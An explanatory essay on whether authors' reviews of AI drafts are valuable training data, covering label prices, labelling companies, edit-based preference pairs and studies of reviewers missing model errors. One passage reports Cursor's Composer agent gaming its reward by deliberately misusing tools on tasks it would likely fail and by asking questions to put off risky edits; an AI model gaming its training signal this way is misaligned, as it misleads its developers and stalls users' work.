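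A developer who buys labels can also choose what people judge. If its model is weak at contract law, the developer can write prompts about contracts and hire lawyers to compare the answers. Authors, by contrast, review drafts on whatever they are writing about, and many of those drafts will be on subjects where the model already does well.

The buyer of preference labels also chooses the model that writes the answers. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model's answers have their own patterns. His former team at the AI company Hugging Face bought a small set of labels on one model's answers and tried to use them on another model, without success. An author's draft, by contrast, may come from a competitor's model or from one that its developer has already replaced. Some authors use several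 models for one article and don't remember which of them wrote what.

The buyer also chooses the labellers, as OpenAI did when it screened them for InstructGPT, and can drop anyone whose answers look careless. A developer who collects articles from the web has no such control over who wrote them. Even good data can be wasted. Lambert warns that labels tend to go stale before anyone uses them if they don't fit a team's existing training software.

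Companies may also be paying for exclusivity. Lambert reports that vendors' contracts often forbid buyers from releasing what they make with the data. A published article gives no developer an advantage over rivals, because they can all collect it, so its price as training data could be close to zero even if it were useful to all of them.

The value to readers grows with the number of readers, because the author checks a draft only once. If 100 readers would each have spent 20 minutes checking the same article, the author's 20 minutes save them more than 33 hours, which at $20 an hour is worth about $670. Most readers wouldn't have checked at all, and they benefit by having fewer false beliefs. That could be worth a great deal in an article about drug doses and very little in one about a film.

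The price of labels is only weak evidence that authors produce something valuable when they review a model's drafts. Developers will pay for judgements that meet their own specifications, but we can't infer from this what they would pay for the judgements authors make anyway. The author's time is worth the same $7 or $28 however much or little developers would pay for those judgements.

### Who gets the money

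Advisor Perspectives reported in February 2026 that investors valued the labelling companies Surge AI and Mercor at $25 billion and $10 billion. Mercor's three founders were 22 and already billionaires when Angelo wrote about them.

The contractors' work is less secure than their hourly rates suggest. Horgan cites a *New York Times* report from July 2026 that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. If the average rate was still near $86 an hour, that would pay for about an hour and a half of work per person each day. Some people work full time and others hardly at all, and Mercor warned Horgan by email that joining its pool "does not guarantee immediate work".

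Katya found the first project interesting and well paid, and was counting on the money to rent a flat. Two days after Katya started, the project was paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the client had cancelled it. The next offer from Mercor arrived on a Sunday evening, with a briefing 45 minutes after signing. Katya accepted and worked until too tired to continue. Nobody had told the workers on the first project whose model they were training, 凤凰网 reports.

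Workers who ask for better pay can lose their jobs. The labelling company Appen dismissed a group of people who rated AI output, then later reinstated them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, saw this as part of a wider pattern of technology companies retaliating quickly against people who organise for better pay. Other researchers argued that AI companies deliberately play down how much their products depend on human feedback.

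### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued that people who supply useful data deserve payment even if, unlike contractors, they have no contract. They wrote that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of watching people use free services, and so ignore the users' part in creating it. If companies treated data at least partly as the product of labour, users would have a reason to supply better data and would get a share of what it earns. The researchers expected the dominant companies to resist this change because they benefit from getting the data free.

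*ChatGPT is Awesome and Scary*, by the researcher Nick Vincent, lists the ways ordinary internet users may have helped to build the chatbot. Many wrote the web pages, books or Wikipedia articles that its predecessors trained on. Others only voted on links on Reddit, a discussion site, and so selected training data for OpenAI without knowing it. To assemble one of the datasets for GPT-3, OpenAI took web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept those whose links had earned at least three points from other users.

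This is the same general kind of selection that authors apply to a model's drafts. Because Reddit published the scores, OpenAI could filter millions of pages with a rule that fits in one line of code.

Vincent suggests that the public might eventually receive a "data dividend", a share of the profits from models that everyone helped to make. But he is mainly interested in what he calls "data leverage". People could influence how companies build and use AI by jointly threatening to withhold their data or give it to a competitor.

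The obvious objection is that each person's share would be tiny. If Meta had divided the $8 million that Lambert estimates for Llama 2's preference labels among a million contributors, each would have received $8, and identifying and paying them could have used up a good part of the money. Vincent accepts that most models would hardly change if one person's data disappeared, and so wants people to act collectively.

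Critics of paying for data also worry about privacy, since people who are short of money would have the strongest reason to sell personal information. Payment might also lower the quality of the data. Reddit votes were a useful filter partly because voters were saying what they thought of a link. If each vote had earned a few cents, some people would have voted for links whether or not they liked them.

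There are also two economic reasons to doubt that authors could charge for their reviews. Most authors check a draft because they want the article to be right, and a company has little reason to pay for work people will do anyway. AI labels also limit what people can charge for routine judgements. For less than a cent, a model can judge which of two drafts is clearer, so a person can charge more only by noticing something the model would miss.

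### Votes that nobody pays for

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best case for the other side. Visitors to its website type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one, or declare a tie. Arena turns the votes into a widely followed ranking of AI models. In 2026 it reached about $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Lambert, roughly eight months after it began to sell comparison testing to companies. (Annualised revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year, so Arena had not yet earned that much.)

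Visitors make the same sort of comparison that labelling companies pay contractors to make, but they receive no wages. In return they get answers from leading models, which many of them presumably consider a fair exchange. Supporters of data as labour would object to exchanging a free service for work that earns someone else a great deal of money.

Arena's customers pay for the software, the analysis and the ranking's reputation as well as the votes, so its revenue doesn't give a price per vote. But a business this large would be hard to explain if ordinary people's judgements were worthless, so it gives some support to the comparison between unpaid choices and paid labels.

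Arena's votes are easier to sell than an author's private choices, though. For every vote, Arena can record the prompt, both answers, the models that wrote them and the voter's choice. Most of this information is missing from a published article. Arena also decides which models appear, and it collects enough votes that careless ones matter less.

### Editors who repair AI text

Some people are paid, often badly, to review AI drafts before publication. Willison (2024) quoted Catrina Cowart, who edited such drafts to make them sound human. Cowart cut stiff words such as "therefore" and had to check every fact, because the model invented small details in throwaway lines where few readers would look for them. Cowart said, "It's tedious, horrible work, and they pay you next to nothing for it."

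Cowart was doing both verification and editing, as defined here, and both are harder than picking the better of two answers. If pay followed the difficulty of the judgement, this work would earn more than labelling. This is only one account, from a time when models made more mistakes. Still, such work plausibly pays badly, since a publisher that uses AI to save money on writers has little reason to spend the savings on editors.

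Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who lost a job in 2024, has since been criticising AI-written news articles for Mercor, Futurism reports. He and Cowart need similar skills, and both spend their time finding what is wrong with a model's prose. But Mercor's clients want the criticism and are paying generalists $40 to $70 an hour for this type of work, whereas Cowart's employer wanted a clean article and had no use for a list of the model's mistakes.

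A publisher that saved each draft next to the corrected version might have training data to sell as well as an article. The editor would get none of the money from selling the data unless the contract provided for it.

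## What models learn from choices, edits and corrections

A draft saved with its corrected version closely resembles the data that developers already buy. How much a model can learn from it depends on how much of the reviewer's judgement the record captures and whether the model being trained still writes like the one that produced the draft.

| What the person does | What a developer can record | How it becomes a training example |
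|---|---|---|
| Votes on an answer | The answer and a yes or no | A reward model learns to predict the chance of a yes |
| Compares two answers | Both answers and the winner | The winner is the preferred version, the loser the rejected one |
| Picks one of four | All four answers and the pick | The pick forms a pair with each of the other three |
| Edits a draft | The draft and the edited text | The edited text is the preferred version, the draft the rejected one |
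| Explains what is wrong | The draft and the criticism | A model rewrites the draft, and the rewrite is the preferred version |

### Votes and accepted suggestions

Of these kinds of feedback, a vote records the least information. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user of Meta's chatbot would attach a heart emoji to an answer. They used a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the chatbot would normally have to send about 100 million messages to collect that many. Many users who liked an answer presumably left no heart, and the training data treated those answers as negative examples.

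They then trained a Llama 3 model to raise this score along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained with no weight on them, but it did worse on helpfulness and safety. Its answers also became noticeably more cheerful. Models trained too hard for hearts began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as a warm goodbye, and it's unclear from the record whether they liked the goodbye or the answer.

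Programmers vote without meaning to when they accept or ignore a suggestion from a coding tool. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor uses these choices. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

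0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance is above one in four. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had far fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

The rate at which users accept suggestions can be a misleading training target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that training its Copilot assistant for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to measure how much accepted text programmers kept, and a new model raised that amount by 20%.

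Cursor also measures whether people keep its coding agent's edits. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the agent on users' reactions to its work. The rate at which its edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the agent learned two ways to avoid penalties. The developers had been discarding examples with incorrect tool use, so it learned to misuse tools on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers had to change the scoring to stop both.

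### How one edit becomes a pair

Comparisons and picks contain more detail, because they show what the person turned down. An edit goes further and shows what the person wanted instead. The false sentence about InstructGPT from earlier gives this pair:

- Rejected: OpenAI hired about 400 contractors to train InstructGPT.
- Preferred: OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT.

When an author edits a model's text, the developer can assume that the author prefers the edited version, so nobody has to compare the two. If the edit changes only one number in a sentence, the fault is also much easier to locate than when two separate samples differ throughout.

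Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but takes each text's score from the language model itself:

score = β × ln(probability of the text now / probability before training)

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the correct sentence twice as likely as before and the false one half as likely. Their scores are about 0.07 and −0.07, so the formula gives the correct sentence a 53% chance of being preferred, and training continues to push the scores apart.

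This has a weakness, because only the gap between the scores matters. If the correct sentence became half as likely and the false one an eighth as likely, the gap would be the same, but the model would be less likely to write either sentence. This seems especially likely to happen with pairs that differ by only a small edit.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a developer can also train a model to imitate the edited text, or to reduce the amount of editing people do. They tested imitation, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a combination of the two on summaries and emails. A language model simulated the users, with hidden preferences such as bullet points or a professional greeting. Some training data came from thorough users, who edited to satisfy all their preferences at once, and some from partial users, who addressed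 only a few at a time.

The table shows how much a thorough user then had to change the trained model's answers, relative to their length. Lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
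| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to imitate thoroughly edited summaries helped a great deal, but imitating partly edited ones hardly helped. Direct preference optimization (DPO) did better on emails but made one set of summaries worse than no training. Combining the methods gave by far the best results on summaries, but this is possible only if someone has kept the original draft. No real people took part, and people's edits are likely to be messier.

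### What professional writers changed

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) collected edits from writers. They started with published paragraphs, mostly fiction from *The New Yorker*, but also travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each answered about a third of the instructions, producing 1,057 paragraphs averaging about 205 words.

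In a pilot, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged their 50 or so descriptions into seven kinds of fault:

- clichés
- unnecessary exposition, which repeats a point or spells out what readers can infer
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- a lack of specific detail
- awkward word choice and phrasing
- inconsistent tense

Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing then edited the full set. They made 8,035 edits, or between seven and eight per paragraph. Of the seven kinds of problem they edited, awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. Nearly three-quarters of the edits replaced text, 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added to it. The three models had similar faults in similar proportions.

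The writers earned $100 for each batch of 25 paragraphs, which took them about three hours. Each paragraph therefore took about seven minutes and cost $4, which is within the range that Lambert gives for a single preference label. For that price, the researchers got a preferred and a rejected version, a quality score for each version, and several faults marked and named in the text.

To check that the edits were improvements, 12 of the writers ranked different versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing who or what had edited them. They never judged paragraphs they had edited themselves. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.5 for writers' versions, 2.0 for model-edited versions and 2.5 for unedited paragraphs. A writer's version ranked first 65% of the time, so the assumption that the edited text is better holds on average but not for every pair.

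The collection is good evidence that writers' taste can become training data. But none of the seven kinds of fault it covers is a factual error, so it can't show how much a model would learn from corrected facts.

### A reward model trained on edits

The collection later grew to 1,282 pairs, and *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* used 1,000 of them to train reward models. Each pair provided four training examples. In two, the model chose the better paragraph, with the paragraphs in opposite orders. In the other two, it scored the quality of each paragraph. The best reward model averaged 74.3% accuracy across five collections of people's judgements about writing.

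The reward model scored 99.8% on one collection of pairs, each with one text by a person and one by a model. An AI detector scored 100% on the same pairs, so recognising machine text was enough to do well. Without that collection, the reward model's average accuracy drops to about 68%. On votes by visitors to Arena, a site that ranks models, its accuracy was 51%, no better than chance. The reward model had learned what trained writers like, which doesn't seem to match what Arena's visitors vote for.

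The researchers then tested whether it could improve a model's drafts. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the writers' edits, so that the models could find faults and rewrite them. For each of 100 first drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers dropped any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked three texts each time:

| Text | Average rank |
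|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| Edited version chosen at random | 2.09 |
| Edited version with the highest reward score | 1.58 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing well among the edited versions. Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of pairs. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when its two scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A thousand edited paragraphs were therefore enough to train a reward model that was useful for judging this kind of writing but could not replace the writers.

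### Corrections in words

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared written criticism directly with ordinary preference labels. Annotators read two answers from a Llama model, chose the better one, marked passages they liked or disliked, and gave reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one. Each rewrite gave a new pair, with the text after the change preferred to the text before it.

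All this took annotators 455 seconds per pair of answers, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. Much of the work in either case is reading two long answers closely. The researchers then trained models on the different kinds of pairs, and four people compared the results:

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| Plain preference labels | 1465 |
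| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

The 169-point lead over plain labels means the best model should win about 73% of direct comparisons. But the study was small, and the lead could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. DPO sometimes failed completely on the step-by-step pairs, so the researchers used a different training method for those pairs.

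These annotators were doing a set task. People who complain to a chatbot have other aims, and their complaints have proved harder to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for complaints in logs of real conversations. Some users rephrased the request, some said the answer was wrong, some explained how to fix it, and others asked for missing information. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original requests, either with or without seeing the complaint, and smaller models learned to imitate them. One of these models, Vicuna-7B, had the following results with logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations:

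| New answers used for training | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Longer, harder questions (WildBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| To requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| To the same kind of requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints improved the model on short questions but made it worse than before on longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already make their wishes clear in longer requests, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Praise was also unreliable, because users sometimes praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

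Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, had more success with WildChat by training a reward model on users' reactions. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A model sorted such reactions into levels from 1, for outright rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction. Removing the unclear ones left 186,000 examples. The reward model estimates the chance that a reaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, then adds the three chances to 1 to get the answer's score. Chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

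The larger version of this reward model was 69.7% accurate on the hardest part of one standard test, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another test it scored 86.0%, well below the top model's 95.1%. It was built on a newer language model than the Llama-based models it was compared with, so the feedback may not account for all of its success. For the same amount of data, feedback from more people gave better results, which is an advantage of collecting it from ordinary users rather than a small team of labellers.

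However, the feedback needed careful filtering. The researchers corrected 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, in which users had complained about a justified refusal. Without that correction, the smaller version's accuracy at preferring refusals of unsafe requests was 28.5% instead of 90.4%. Users' ordinary reactions can be about as useful as commissioned labels, but the developer has to do some of the quality control that a labelling company would otherwise do.

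### Why a label loses value when it moves

Preference data is also tied to the model that produced the samples. Lambert's example in Interconnects, a failed attempt at Hugging Face, involved only one small contract, but there is good reason to expect the problem.

Training on a preference pair makes a model more likely to write one particular text and less likely to write another. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the model-written paragraphs that Chakrabarty and colleagues collected. Edits that remove it are useful for training a model that uses it that often. If a newer model uses it in one paragraph in 1,000, the same edits correct almost nothing, and they don't address whatever the newer model overuses instead.

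Cursor's developers improve the Tab model with a calculation that assumes the suggestions came from the current version, so their data starts to become outdated as soon as they update the model. They therefore release a new version and collect new reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. For Composer, the cycle takes about five hours. By this standard, someone who publishes an article months after a model drafted it is supplying very old data.

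Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used their reward model to train a Llama model. The reward model picked the best and worst of several Llama answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained Llama on these pairs using DPO. With answers generated before training began, the average score on six benchmarks barely changed, from 58.1 to 58.6. When the current model generated new answers during training, the score reached 62.6. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model generated eight answers per prompt during training but only four beforehand.

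The same experiment suggests that a reward model can apply people's old judgements to another model, even when the original answers are out of date. The conversations in WildChat were with OpenAI's models, but a reward model trained on them improved a Llama model by judging its new answers. This kind of reuse should work best when the two models have similar faults, as the three in Chakrabarty's study did. It may work badly when the texts are very different, as when Fein and colleagues' reward model went from judging human stories to judging AI ones.

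### Reviewed text on the web

A reviewed article on the web usually comes without its draft. With no rejected version to compare it to, a developer's simplest option is to train a model to imitate the article. GitHub found imitation limiting with Copilot, because good examples can't explicitly teach a model what makes a suggestion bad.

The experiment by Misra and colleagues suggests that imitation works much better when the editing is thorough. A carefully revised article may be as useful to a developer as any other good article, but a model trained on lightly revised articles will mostly learn the habits of the model that drafted them.

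A developer could try to reconstruct a pair of preferred and rejected texts from a published article. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o infer an instruction from a published paragraph. A developer could do the same with an article, then have its own current model write a competing version. The rejected text would at least come from the right model, but this assumes that the published article is better, which will often be false. The method also works equally well with articles written entirely by people, so human review of an AI draft adds nothing to it.

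The company that runs the writing tool is in a much better position to learn from an author's review, because it can have the prompt, the draft and every edit, and it knows which model it was using. If it keeps those records and trains on them soon enough, ordinary review can provide much the same information as a commissioned label, and sometimes more. If the author copies the draft into another program before correcting it, the company doesn't receive the corrections.

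## How often reviewers catch a model's errors

A writing tool that records an author's corrections also records the sentences the author left unchanged. A developer will probably treat those sentences as approved, and readers of a published article do much the same. Both rely on the author having read the draft closely enough to notice its errors.

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch a model's errors by giving them output with errors in known places. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong items that a reviewer accepts, and the keep rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer leaves unchanged. Researchers need both rates because a reviewer could get a false-accept rate of zero by rejecting everything, or a keep rate of 100% by accepting everything.

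### Doctors' replies and company reports

In some health systems, a model drafts replies to patients' messages, and the doctor edits and sends them. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors properly, a false-accept rate of 65% to 75%. The doctors were experts reading the kind of short text they handle at work, but the experiment was small and involved no real patients.

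Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger test with 2,784 paid annotators. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether it was right. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, and modelled the errors on those that language models make in this task. Four of the last seven figures were wrong. The share of annotators who noticed depended heavily on the type of error:

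| What was wrong with the figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A slip or invention, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| It came from the wrong year or category in the table | About 77% |
| It broke the rules for which emissions count | 31% |

Annotators missed most errors of the last type even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected correct figures. Recognising that one figure was correct required understanding a technical distinction, and only 21% of annotators accepted it.

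Annotators spent an average of 48 seconds on each later table, and about as long on tables they misjudged as on those they got right. Every annotator had suggestions throughout the task, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

An author with the source open should usually notice "400 contractors" where the source has 40. They are much more likely to miss a real figure cited for something it doesn't measure.

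### Working out a false-accept rate

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 AI answers about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only a model's explanation of the answer.

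The researchers report accuracy, which is the share of judgements that were right, and acceptance, which is the share of answers that people marked as correct. If f is the false-accept rate and k is the keep rate, then

acceptance = 0.7k + 0.3f

accuracy = 0.7k + 0.3(1 − f)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f, and adding them gives k:

f = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

k = (acceptance + accuracy − 0.3) / 1.4

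People with the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers and judged 85.7% correctly. So f is (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 26%, and k is (0.715 + 0.857 − 0.3) / 1.4, or about 91%. The same sums for the other groups give:

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers kept | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 26% | 91% | 11% |
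| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | 83.1% | 19% | 84% | 9% |
| A model's explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 60% | 98% | 21% |

The groups' accuracy differed by only five points, which could be chance. Yet people who saw an explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the full article, and felt just as confident. Review helped in every group, since 30% of the answers were wrong to begin with, but many errors remained. How much those errors affect a model trained on the accepted answers depends on the false-accept rate.

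Irons and colleagues told the explaining model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes pointed out an error anyway. Participants believed that a different AI was checking the answer. The 60% figure therefore shows what happens when people rely on a biased check, and an unbiased one could do much better. But the researchers excluded people who had hardly opened the evidence, so all three groups were probably more careful than the average reviewer.

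Checking 20 claims at 46 seconds each would take about 15 minutes. An author who first has to find the sources will need much longer.

### Automation bias and anchoring

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated answer and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An author risks errors of omission by checking only the sentences in a draft that a model has listed as doubtful.

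An experiment with mammograms shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

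| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were good. Experience clearly helped only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong.

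Anchoring is a related tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured its effect on data labelling by comparing people who saw a model's suggestions with people who worked unaided. Their 410 annotators read quotes from community conversations, many about vaccination in New York, and chose matching themes from a list. Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers counted a theme if at least three had chosen it.

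For the New York quotes, unaided annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested, while annotators who saw the suggestions chose 81–87%. They did so whether or not the screen said the suggestions came from an AI, so trust in machines is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided, and on 38% when the software had already highlighted the suggestions.

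This task has no single right answer, so the annotators weren't necessarily making mistakes. Some may have noticed a theme they would otherwise have overlooked. But the suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the labels. Annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four quotes without the suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4 also looked better when judged against the labels made with suggestions. Its score for matching the annotators rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

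Annotators who drift towards the model's suggestions add less that the model didn't already have, even if they consider every label carefully and stand by it. This is a more basic problem for Gwern's argument than a missed error.

### Evidence of the opposite mistake

People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the public and cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point on a military identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which may explain why they were harder to mislead than the radiologists.

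*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the task, while the four gave experts tasks from their own field. But expertise doesn't always prevent the bias. The doctors and radiologists were also working in their own fields, and a wrong draft or rating misled most of them.

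### Code review

There is less evidence on how many errors people catch in AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labelling the change as human or AI work made no clear difference, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was more complex. An older experiment by Perry and colleagues, which did include an unaided group, gave 47 participants programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more confident that it was secure.

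Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers at work and interviewed them. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, but none mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems that nobody had pointed out.

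*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who corrected whom when a person and several AI agents ran three X-ray experiments together. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the lower-ranking agents made. The lead agent caught many of the others, as well as some of the person's mistakes, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. The record can't include errors that nobody noticed, and this was real work rather than a controlled test, but the human was clearly only one of several useful reviewers.

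Sometimes no human reviews the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes that did show such signs was typically about eight percentage points lower, and for "fleet operators", the most automated group, it was below 30%.

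Human review comments per thousand lines also fell, and by June 2026 they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Better code may partly explain the drop, but a drop would also be expected if the same number of people had far more code to read.

In The Renegade Coder's *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward*, the lecturer and software maintainer Jeremy Grifski admits to skimming most proposed changes and leaving the rest to automated tests, trusting that the person who wrote the code knew what they were doing. That trust has no basis if a chatbot wrote the code. Grifski also worries that people who only review will gradually lose the skills reviewing requires, and reports having lost some already.

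### Whether review saves time

Checking a model's draft can cancel the time it saves. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators took 54 seconds per New York quote on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions. They also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain some of the increase.

Studies conflict on whether AI drafts save doctors time on patient messages. A New York University study found that drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But researchers who examined 146,000 conversations at a rural health system concluded that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing the replies themselves, as Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports. Quick approval isn't necessarily a benefit, since the fastest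 group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues let through the most errors.

### Labels that workers got from a model

A company that pays for human judgements may get model output instead. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that detects model-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Workers had an incentive to use one because they could finish faster and earn more.

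Later work suggests the problem varies greatly between marketplaces. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. They estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific, another marketplace, had used a model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they detected none. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

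Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a model, so their figures are estimates. The simple questions that researchers usually include to catch inattentive people don't help much, because models can pass them. In another survey, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers reported seeing some that a model had produced. The other 56 may have had honest workers or may not have noticed.

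All these studies cover written answers. Chatbot use could be harder to detect in preference labels, because a worker who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on its choice leaves no text to examine. The company would then pay the human rate for a model's judgement.

Checking whether workers agree with one another wouldn't expose this, and might even reward it. Two people who consult the same model will tend to give the same answer, and so look unusually reliable. The annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions also agreed more often, although they weren't doing anything dishonest.

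This could also affect research on human reviewers, if some participants asked a model for help without saying so. The experiments on emissions tables, science articles and community conversations all recruited people through Prolific, where this seems to be rarer.

### What improves review

Showing people the evidence for a claim helps more than showing them an argument for it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people judged a model's wrong answers most accurately when they saw sources but no explanation, and its correct answers most accurately when they saw both. Irons and colleagues gave one group three matching paragraphs instead of the full article, and the benefit was less clear. That group accepted fewer wrong answers than people with the full article, but also rejected more correct ones, so they may just have been more suspicious. They took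 13 seconds less per answer. The full article seemed to work better for answers that drew on several parts of it.

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the model's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* cites as a way to reduce over-reliance. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a collection of labelled text in several languages, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own. The model still helped by finding cases that people had overlooked. An author could similarly look up a figure before reading the one in the draft.

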